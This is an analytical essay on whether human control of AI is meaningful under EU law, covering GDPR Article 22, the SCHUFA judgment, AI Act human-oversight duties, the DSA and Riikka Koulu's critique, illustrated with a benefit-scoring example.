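# Can Humans Meaningfully Control AI Systems? Critiques of Human Control in AI Law

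## What do laws require when they ask for human control of AI?

In law, human control of AI means people's power to determine what a system does and to prevent or change its outputs before they take effect. Many laws now require some form of it. In the European Union, three regulations matter most: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data; the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms; and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sets stricter rules for riskier systems. All three require human involvement, though at different stages and for different tasks. Legal scholars, including Riikka Koulu of the University of Helsinki, doubt that this involvement gives people much control.

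Suppose a woman applies for a housing benefit. The agency's software compares her declared income with tax records, gives the claim a risk score of 82 out of 100 and recommends refusal. A caseworker opens the file, sees the score and recommendation, and clicks to confirm the refusal, which goes out in a letter under his name.

Whether a human controlled a decision made with AI can be hard to establish, for both conceptual and practical reasons. Suppose a caseworker decides benefit claims with the help of a software-generated score. Control might require only that he could have chosen differently, or it might require that he read the file, understood the score and reached his own view. Until someone settles which, "a human was in control" has no definite meaning. Even with a clear definition, a caseworker with a long queue of files and no view of how the software built its score may be unable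 to meet it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, and gives an application for a public benefit as one of its examples. In such cases, neither the claimant nor the caseworker can see the reasons.

### Article 22 GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR is the oldest of the provisions and the only one that already applies in full to the benefit claim. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a benefit does. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this as a general prohibition that binds organisations whether or not anyone complains, although the wording suggests a right that each person has to invoke.

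The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must itself contain suitable safeguards, which according to the CJEU include the same three rights. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

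Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the caseworker's click counts as human involvement, the article and its safeguards no longer apply. The claimant loses the right to demand human intervention under the GDPR, along with the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the regulation ties to automated decisions. She may still have an ordinary appeal under national administrative law. But under Article 22, a click without real review leaves her worse off than if the agency had openly let the software refuse her. The agency therefore has a reason to add a human step, but Article 22 gives it little reason to make that step meaningful.

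The EU's national data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, in which they said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Whether the caseworker meets this standard depends on whether he may grant a claim against the recommendation without asking a superior, whether he knows enough about the score to disagree with it, and whether he looks at the tax records or only at the score.

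Operators with formal authority to override an AI system can also fail to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data processing by the EU's own institutions, makes this point in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a technical paper that disclaims any legal interpretation. Operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system's recommendation later turns out to have been right. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that they are dealing with automation and to design the oversight accordingly.

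The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has put a version of the regulators' test into statute, making its law more explicit than the GDPR about token human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. But the Act also allows more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does. It keeps a general prohibition only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. Other significant decisions can be solely automated as long as people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention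 and contest the result.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

In a dispute about a loan, the CJEU had to consider a human step that came later in the process. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a consumer will repay and supplies it to banks and other clients. A woman identified as OQ was refused credit after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision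 under Article 22.

The answer, in the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21, OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was yes, provided the client "draws strongly" on the score. The Court worked through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden described the score as automatically produced.
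- The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court also reasoned, on policy grounds, that there would be a gap in protection if the score were mere preparation and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker, or from the bank, because a bank generally does not know how the score was produced. Organisations could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

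This considerably changes the position of a human who is only nominally involved. The CJEU treated the scoring, which involved no human, as the decision and asked how much the eventual outcome depended on it. It did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's file. A bank clerk who always follows the score cannot turn it into a human decision. The scoring is then unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplied a valid one.

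How far this applies to welfare agencies is less certain. The judgment's reasoning about circumvention relied on three parties being involved, with one company producing the score and another issuing the refusal. In the benefit case, one agency may do both, and it cannot claim to lack information about its own software. The same logic would seem to apply, since a score can determine the outcome no matter who runs the software, but the judgment does not decide the point.

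"Draws strongly" is also hard to measure because it has no threshold. The obvious evidence is how often staff follow the score, and "almost all cases" was enough here. But that rate doesn't distinguish a caseworker who studies every file and agrees with a good system 97 times out of 100 from one who never opens a file. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what happened in the cases where the software was wrong.

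### The AI Act: what the overseer must be able to do

Article 22 specifies little about what the human should do once present. The AI Act is much more detailed. It requires what it calls "human oversight" of high-risk systems, meaning that someone watches the system and corrects it when needed. High-risk systems include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. In the example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the welfare agency.

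The provider's part is in Article 14. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider may build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable the overseer to do:

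- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. This covers two rather different jobs. The caseworker might know that the software copes badly with irregular income and watch for it in each file. But a sudden jump in refusals across the whole region shows up only in aggregate figures, which he may never see.
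- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The Act singles out systems that make recommendations for humans to decide on, which is exactly the caseworker's situation.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 might mean that 82 per cent of such claims prove unfounded, or that this claim looks riskier than 82 per cent of the others. If only one claim in fifty is unfounded, the second reading is compatible with the woman very probably being entitled to her money.
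- (d) Decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. This comes closest to control in the ordinary sense of the word.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. That is easy to picture on a factory robot. In a benefits office it would mean suspending the scoring of everyone's claims, a power that few agencies are likely to give to a single caseworker.

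The list is demanding. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that it presumes almost superhuman capacities in the overseer. The provider's legal duty is milder, since it only has to *enable* these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no share of errors that overseers must catch and no minimum time per case. It requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, and does not address the empirical question of whether awareness helps.

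The Act is stricter in one situation, when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, for instance by matching faces on camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers two checks disproportionate, and those are the settings in which a false match could lead to someone being detained.

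Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The central one, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must tell people, including the housing benefit claimant, that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

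The data protection regulators had also used the words "competence" and "authority", and training and support are useful additions. But the division of labour has a weakness, because the caseworker's ability to do what Article 14 describes depends heavily on his workload, which the agency controls and the software company does not. Article 26 expressly preserves the agency's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time per file, but the text does not specify how much.

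On one point, the AI Act is better protected than Article 22 of the GDPR against token human involvement. Adding a human step to a decision can remove the GDPR's protection. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, however, a provider cannot take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, quotes this passage. Human involvement may still help a provider show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which can take it out of the category. That exception is never available for systems that profile people, and a risk score for benefit claimants is hard to describe as anything but profiling. If the draft stands, such a system would remain high-risk even if a person made the final decision.

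### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA requires human involvement at an even later stage, when a user complains about a decision. An online platform can remove a post or suspend an account entirely automatically, but it must offer the user an internal complaint procedure. It must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

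This is probably the only workable arrangement for platforms that remove content in very large volumes, since nobody could read everything first. But it is a weaker form of control, because the output takes effect before any person sees it and people review only the cases in which someone complains. Schwemer and Koivisto question whether review after the event can repair the harm done by a wrongful removal. A post about an election, for example, is of little use if it is restored after the vote. If a welfare office adopted the DSA's model, software could refuse a benefit and a caseworker would get involved only once the claimant objected, by which time she might have missed the rent.

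### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In the EU, the usual terms for these arrangements come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of outside experts that the Commission appointed. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which contains principles that the AI Act refers to in a recital, distinguished three approaches. Human in the loop means a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human on the loop means a human can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human in command means a human can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it in any particular situation.

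Later writers mostly use "on the loop" more narrowly, for a system that decides by default while a human can step in. In either sense, the terms help show how little the EU provisions have in common. An organisation needs a human in the loop to stay outside Article 22 GDPR, and since SCHUFA that person's contribution must carry weight. A human on the loop satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not require anyone to approve outputs one by one, except for biometric identification. None of the three terms fits the DSA well.

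Being in command is a different kind of power, such as the power of an agency's management or a legislature to decide whether to score benefit claimants at all. The caseworker can set aside the score in a particular case, but has no say over whether the agency buys the software, what data it learned from or the threshold at which it recommends refusal.

### The state of the law in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, do not yet apply. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force a few days before that date and postponed the requirements. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits, credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for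 AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

Public bodies may have longer to comply. Legal 500's practitioners' note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A welfare agency that installs scoring software next spring and doesn't change its design could therefore run it for three years before Article 14 applied, although Article 22 GDPR, with the SCHUFA judgment, would govern it throughout.

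The delay affects content as well as timing, because the documents that would give "effectively overseen" a practical meaning are still missing. The May 2026 drafts cover only classification. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements. By late November, it had not adopted even the classification guidelines in final form.

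Technical standards are late too. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated by its research service in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. The standard on human oversight has the working title prEN 18229-1. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe it as a working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, by early 2026. They give the last quarter of that year as the target for completing the full set of standards. The Omnibus fixed the new dates without tying them to the standards,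 so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the human oversight standard is unfinished.

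## What is Riikka Koulu's case against human control as a legal safeguard?

Riikka Koulu made her case in two 2020 articles, when the EU's AI policy still consisted mainly of strategies and ethical guidelines and the Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act. In *Human Control over Automation*, she examined why EU policymakers recommended human control so readily, and called their focus on it "insufficient and misguided". In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, she asked what people contribute to legal decisions, and whether they can still contribute it when their job is to supervise software.

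In the first article, Koulu asked why EU policymakers recommended that people supervise automated systems. Decades of research on how people work with machines had found that they supervise them badly, because they get bored, trust the machine too readily or stop reacting to frequent alerts. Koulu saw two possible explanations. Policymakers either held false beliefs about what supervision can achieve or wanted human control for some reason other than actual supervision. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, had written in 2003 of "human pretensions of control over technological systems". Koulu took the phrase to mean that people may make a show of control more than they exercise it, and wanted to know whether this was true of EU policy.

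### The 1951 list of what people and machines do best

Koulu traces the idea of human control to American aviation research after the Second World War, and above all to a report from 1951. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, wrote it with nine colleagues for a government board that was planning a new air traffic control system and had to decide which tasks to automate. The report contains eleven statements about who does what better, which later researchers named the Fitts list:

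| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
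| Exercising judgement | |

The list treats people and machines as two separate kinds of worker, so designing a system means dividing tasks between them. In Koulu's account, this way of thinking lasted longer than the technology of 1951. It became politically useful during the Apollo space programme, because an astronaut at the controls compared favourably with supposedly over-automated Soviet spacecraft. Later researchers paid more attention to how people and machines work together, but they kept citing the list, if only to criticise it. Koulu finds the same division in EU policy, which treats the human and the system as separate and puts the human in charge.

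The 1951 report fits this history less well. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) warned against a design in which machines would run air traffic and people would monitor them. They argued that people with little to do become inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and that someone who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They concluded that machines should generally monitor people. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

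The overseer role in the AI Act therefore derives from the Fitts list but reverses its advice. In the housing benefit example, the 1951 advice would have the caseworker decide the claim and the software check for his mistakes, such as an overlooked document. The agency instead has the software assess the claim and the caseworker check the software. The 1951 advice supports Koulu's main argument, since it shows that the warning about human supervisors is as old as the list. But it weakens her history, in which the list came first and later research exposed its limits.

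De Winter and Dodou (2011), two engineers at Delft who defend the list, make the same complaint about the literature as a whole in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They show that the report anticipated problems for which later authors got the credit, such as the loss of skills that people no longer practise. They also note that eleven years later Fitts himself called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

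Koulu shows that the Commission's division between human and machine resembles Fitts's, but she doesn't trace how the Commission came to it from Fitts. The belief that people and machines are good at different things is common enough that EU policymakers could have picked it up elsewhere. Her argument doesn't depend on the link to Fitts, only on the claim that EU policymakers separated human and machine in a way that hid how decisions really come about. For evidence of this, she turned to their documents.

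### Working backwards from the solution

Koulu's method comes from the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, who calls it "What's the Problem Represented to Be?". Bacchi holds that every policy proposal contains an idea of what is wrong, because what people propose to change shows what they think needs changing. For example, a government that responds to unemployment with training courses treats the problem as a lack of skills among the unemployed rather than a lack of jobs.

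The analyst starts from the proposed solution and works back to the problem it implies. She then asks what assumptions underlie that version of the problem, what it leaves out, and whether there are other ways to think about the matter. Finally, she asks the same questions about her own analysis.

Koulu applied this approach to three documents: the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018, the High-Level Expert Group's ethics guidelines of April 2019, and a Commission communication on "human-centric" AI from the same month. All three present human control as a solution, so she asked what problem with AI it was meant to solve.

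In the strategy, the Commission wanted to strengthen European industry and named a lack of trust and accountability as the main obstacle. The expert group also worried about trust, partly because people who mistrust AI might not use it and its benefits would be lost. But the group also saw a threat to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to determine their own lives, and proposed human oversight to protect it. The Commission copied the group's recommendations on oversight into its communication almost word for word.

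Koulu then looks at the documents' grammar. The strategy says that AI systems "display intelligent behaviour" and take actions, and that AI technologies need data to improve, when it could have said that developers choose techniques that need data. The guidelines say that AI systems may deceive, herd and condition people. When describing things people must have done, such as choosing a design or putting a system to use, the documents tend to use the passive voice or make the system the subject. Koulu concludes that they present technology as the actor and its risks as a kind of tidal wave that everyone else can only brace for.

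Treating technology as the actor hides the people and organisations behind it. Koulu argues that the strategy overlooks software developers, the institutions that adopt their products and the markets in which they sell them. She connects this to the strategy's narrow choice of legal tools, which includes product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property but leaves out competition, tax, administrative and procedural law. Someone whose housing benefit an agency has refused would most obviously look to administrative and procedural law for help.

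In Koulu's reading, the overseer appears only as an abstraction, with no discussion of whether overseers can do the job, what expertise they need or when they should step in. Ida Koivisto, also at Helsinki, has since called such figures "new humans", according to *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), Universiteit Leiden's report on one of her lectures. Decisions that a person and a system make together are not considered either. For example, if the caseworker sees a score of 82 before opening the file and then finds the income statement suspicious, no one, including him, can say how much of that suspicion came from the score.

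In answer to her opening puzzle, Koulu suggests that policymakers may have wanted a human in the loop because having a person involved makes a decision look legitimate, whether or not that person can supervise anything.

Some of this reading goes further than the documents support. Koulu herself quotes the expert group's statement that AI systems "and the human beings behind them" must be worthy of trust, so the group did not wholly leave those people out. In its checklist, the group told practitioners to identify who would oversee a system, when that person could intervene, and with what tools. Oversight was also one of seven requirements, although Koulu writes that the guidelines imply human control is all that ethical AI requires. The group said that systems which people can oversee less need more testing and stricter governance.

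The argument from grammar is even weaker. A rule that cars must have brakes has cars as its subject, but nobody thinks it is addressed to cars. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise opens with the high-risk system as its subject and does not mention the developer in that sentence, although the duty falls on the provider. Wording can show what drafters habitually overlook, but it is poor evidence of whom they meant to hold responsible. The strongest finding is about content. Three documents put people at the centre of AI, but none includes an explanation of what would make an overseer effective.

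### When a policy idea becomes a legal concept

The guidelines are not legally binding, and Larsson (2021) points out in *AI in the EU* that the expert group declared it was not giving legal advice. Koulu took the guidelines seriously because she expected their concepts to reappear in binding law. She calls this translation of political ideas into legal concepts juridification, and argues that it changes what critics can say.

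While human oversight is only a proposal, anyone can object that it won't work. Once legislators have enacted it, judges and lawyers have to apply it. They can ask whether an organisation has complied and read the requirement strictly, but they have little scope to argue that the legislature chose the wrong safeguard. Koulu uses the term immanent critique for criticism that stays within the law's own assumptions. When Article 14 applies, the benefit claimant's lawyer can argue that the software did not allow effective oversight, or that the caseworker lacked training. An argument that no caseworker could have protected her by overseeing this software will fail unless the lawyer can turn it into a claim that someone broke a rule.

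The forecast was right about the role human oversight would play. Schwemer and Koivisto wrote on Verfassungsblog in 2025 that the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act all use a human in the loop as the primary safeguard against the risks of automation.

It is harder to say whether lawyers have also lost the ability to question it. The SCHUFA judgment shows that judges can recognise an empty human step, which seems to count against Koulu. But the CJEU reached this result by interpreting "decision", a word already in Article 22, and then included another human step, human intervention, among the safeguards it required, which is very close to what Koulu predicted.

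Koulu's claim is about people who apply the law, and legislators are freer to change it. The Digital Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged, but it shows that the EU can reopen the AI Act whenever it wants to. Juridification therefore makes fundamental criticism harder in court without ruling it out in politics.

### The "empty procedural shell"

In the second article, Koulu looks at why human oversight appeals to legislators even though it often fails. One reason is that legal procedures already assume that a person decides, so requiring a person to oversee the software does not change their form. Legislators can create a right to human oversight, and designers can build a review screen, without reopening the question of who holds power over the technology, which Koulu thinks the EU needs to debate.

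Oversight is also attractive because it is easy to prove. Software records who opened a file, when, and which button they pressed. An agency can therefore show an auditor that a human took part in every refusal, but the record looks the same whether or not that person studied the file. Koulu fears that oversight then becomes a value in itself, an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

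Her main example is the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which described four forms that oversight might take:

- A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect. The Commission's example was the rejection of an application for social security benefits, which only a human should be able to issue.
- The output takes effect at once and a person reviews it afterwards, as with a refused credit card application.
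- A person monitors the system while it runs and can intervene, for instance with a stop button.
- Designers build limits into the system in advance. Koulu cites driverless cars that hand control to a human in certain situations.

The housing benefit refusal, which a person confirms with a click, would fit the first and strictest form. The Commission specified when the human comes in but hardly anything about what they do, and Koulu objects that this leaves open how the person and the system must interact for the review to protect anyone.

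Koulu notes that the data protection authorities had already asked for reviewers with authority and competence, which was an attempt to give human control some substance. Those qualities are easy to document with a job description or a training certificate, but it is much harder to document whether the caseworker thought about the claim.

### What legal decisions need from people

Koulu then asks what a human would have to contribute for oversight to have some substance. Koulu finds two such contributions in the way courts and agencies traditionally make decisions, and calls them discretion and the encounter.

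Discretion is the freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. Suppose the woman's declared income differs from her tax record because her employer paid three months of overdue wages at once. A caseworker with discretion can see what happened and disregard the mismatch. Software that compares the two figures will count the mismatch against her unless a designer thought of overdue wages beforehand. Koulu says discretion brings common sense and proportion to legal decisions and prevents gross miscarriages of justice. It also lets the law develop, because unusual cases produce precedents. But discretion takes time. Koulu cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who argues that the pauses and apparent inefficiencies of court procedure may give a judge time to think.

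Discretion also carries the risk of arbitrary decisions, so legal systems constrain it with controls such as public proceedings, sanctions for abuse of power and the duty to give reasons. Koulu argues that all of these controls are designed for a human decision-maker.

The encounter is the meeting between the person who seeks a decision and the person who makes it. Much of what lawyers call a fair hearing assumes such a meeting. Judges show that it took place by giving written reasons that respond to what each side said, especially the losing side. Drawing on the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, Koulu suggests that the chance to speak may matter more to the people concerned than the reasons. A caseworker who confirms a refusal on his screen has not met the claimant in either sense, because she has said nothing to him and he has no reasons of his own to give her.

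Koulu argues that when an agency automates, discretion moves to the design stage. Somebody still has to judge how large an income mismatch must be to matter, how many points it adds to the score and at what score the software should recommend refusal. Caseworkers used to settle such questions file by file, but now system designers and experts from the agency settle them once for every claimant. Koulu calls the result a type of "non-decision making", because the decision consists of applying parameters fixed earlier.

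One consequence, which Koulu only touches on, is that the caseworker still has the duties to listen and to give reasons but has less and less to decide. The designers decide more, but they never meet claimants and don't have to give them reasons.

How much discretion disappears depends on who orders the software and why. Koulu draws on Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in American public administration. Laudon found that agencies tended to use computers to cut costs, centralise control and watch their staff when an outside authority set the aims, but were more likely to improve their internal work when they set their own.

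Koulu qualifies her argument by noting that statutes, decrees and internal guidelines limited caseworkers' discretion long before software did. Agencies and courts also make many routine decisions in which, as she puts it, the human is already out of the loop. Caseworkers exercise little discretion over a standard claim with matching figures, and few claimants would want a meeting about one. Discretion and the encounter between caseworker and claimant become decisive when the standard routine does not apply.

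That concession narrows the complaint to exceptional cases, but it makes oversight harder to design. The overdue wages make the woman's case exceptional, and neither the software nor a caseworker who looks only at the score will detect them. An agency cannot send only the unusual cases to a human unless someone can tell which ones are unusual.

Koulu suggests that turning decision-makers into overseers may speed up the loss of discretion, and she calls for research into how officials actually work with software. The older studies she cites leave a gap in the evidence because they describe computerisation in general and do not compare offices with and without overseers.

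### What survives Article 14

Koulu expected that someone would have to repeat her analysis once guidelines became binding rules. Some of her findings hold up better than others under the AI Act.

Koulu's complaint that developers and organisations are overlooked does not apply to the AI Act, which explicitly assigns duties to the provider and the deployer. The Act still describes the overseer in little detail, though in more detail than the 2019 guidelines did.

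Article 14 names automation bias, so it is no longer true that EU policymakers ignore the research on human supervisors. Human-factors researchers, however, mostly blame the task, because people are bad at watching a system that is usually right and so miss its errors. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but it does not change the task. Fitts and colleagues responded to the same weakness by proposing to give people a different task.

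In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Krištofík (2026) argues that the division between human and machine has survived best. He says the expert group's guidelines and the AI Act both define the human in contrast to technology, as the one who chooses and uses the system as an instrument. Article 1 of the Act promotes "human-centric" AI without defining the term, so readers have to rely on the guidelines. Krištofík wants to replace this framework with one that treats people and machines as parts of a single network.

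His evidence comes mainly from statements of principle, however, and Article 14 is more mixed. It is based on the old picture, in which a person stands outside the system, interprets its output and overrides it if necessary. But the article also includes a warning about automation bias, which makes sense only if the system influences the person judging it. The drafters noticed the entanglement that Koulu describes, but relied on that same person to deal with it.

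Koulu's argument about discretion still holds almost entirely. The power to disregard a score gives overseers real discretion if they have the time and confidence to use it, but it does not let them change the parameters that produced the score.

Koulu writes that research on people and machines can identify the conditions in which human control is worthwhile, and that its scope seems relatively narrow in practice. Koulu doesn't claim that human control is impossible, and none of this shows that it is.

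Koulu's argument that human control is insufficient depends on evidence she did not examine. When she applies Bacchi's last question to her own work, she acknowledges that she takes the failure of human monitoring as given. Much of the research on that failure concerns pilots and industrial plant operators, who watch a process for hours and must react when something goes wrong. A caseworker reads one file at a time and can stop to think. Whether he does better than a bored operator, or does worse because of a long queue of files, cannot be determined from policy documents.

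Koulu is most convincing when she argues that policymakers have misdescribed control. If control includes the power to determine what a system does, then designers, managers and legislators have it and the caseworker does not. Calling his role "human control" suggests that a person is in charge of the whole process, when he can at most correct individual results. This argument doesn't depend on the Fitts list or on how often people catch errors, so it would hold even for an excellent overseer.

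Koulu says much less about what to do instead. She recommends better interaction design, accountability rules that do not place unrealistic expectations on operators, attention to neglected areas of law and a broader debate about power in society. Koulu points out that Bacchi's method isn't meant to produce policy recommendations, but a legislator who accepted Koulu's whole analysis would still not know what to write in place of Article 14. De Winter and Dodou similarly object that theorists who want to replace the Fitts list with ideas of partnership between people and machines give designers no way to decide whether to automate a given task. Legislators likewise have to specify who may refuse a benefit, even if a person and a machine in fact make the decision together.

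The second article contains the beginnings of a test. A legislator could require that someone with the power to grant the claim has heard the claimant and considered what is unusual about her case. Article 22 GDPR partly meets this requirement by letting people express their point of view, but only when the decision was solely automated. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require the overseer to hear the claimant.

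## Does "human control" have a coherent meaning?

Koulu's complaint that EU policymakers misdescribe human control holds only if a correct description is possible. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to give one, and at least four of their accounts are precise enough to test on an actual decision. These accounts differ on when a person must act, and even on whether anyone needs to be there when the system decides. A more radical objection is that no account can work, because it makes no sense to have people correct a machine that an organisation bought for outperforming them.

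### A gate or a switch

The phrase "in the loop" comes from engineering. In a remotely operated robot, sensor readings travel to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, so a person can be part of a real loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that decision systems have no comparable loop. When an agency refuses a benefit, it takes in information from many places and sends out a letter. They think the metaphor mainly makes such systems sound safe.

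Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the familiar terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot "effectively generate a decision output" without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate that blocks the process until the person acts, and the second to a switch that can redirect it.

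A caseworker is "in the loop" if a benefit refusal waits until he clicks "Confirm", and "on the loop" if it goes out at five o'clock unless he clicks "Stop". A small change to the software can turn the first arrangement into the second. A well-known scale of automation puts them at levels five and six, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind rather than degree, because at level six the decision can take effect without him.

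People on the loop can intervene at different times:

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before a particular output takes effect. This need not be fast. A supervisor who reviews the day's refusals overnight, before the letters go out, still counts.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews past outputs, for instance in a weekly audit, and changes how the system will treat later cases. Friday's audit does not by itself help a claimant whom the agency refused on Monday.
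- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits before the system operates and can revise them in the light of results. A car's emergency brake reacts too quickly for any driver to correct it, but someone can adjust how sensitive it is.

Baum and Laux then define an overseer more strictly than someone on the loop. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. By this definition, a mandatory signature is not oversight. A caseworker who must approve every refusal is part of the process that produces refusals, but if he approves them all without reading the files, nobody is checking the decisions. Baum and Laux therefore think that Article 14 of the AI Act, which demands effective oversight, may protect people better than Article 22 GDPR, whose wording an approval step alone could satisfy.

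One person can be both gate and overseer, but he must then check a process he is running himself. Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the software to show the caseworker where his judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

These definitions are clear, but whether someone is in or on the loop depends on which process one applies them to. The caseworker is in the loop for the refusal, but he is neither in nor on the loop for the risk score, since the software calculates it without him and he cannot change it. The outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on this choice, because the CJEU treated the score as the decision. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their analysis cannot settle which output legally counts as a decision.

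### Preventing failures or dealing with them afterwards

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. They define control as operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and serves to detect failures, remedy them or give organisations reasons to avoid them. For example, a software rule that blocks automatic refusals when the income records are incomplete is a form of control, while a right of appeal is a form of oversight.

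Oversight can also aim to prevent harm, but it cannot do so without control. Testers who attack a system before its release may find a dangerous fault, but the fault remains until someone changes the system.

Much of what the AI Act calls human oversight is control in this sense, including the power to disregard an output or press a stop button. The complaint procedure in the Digital Services Act, by contrast, is oversight. So a lawyer and an engineer can agree that a system needs "oversight" but have different safeguards in mind.

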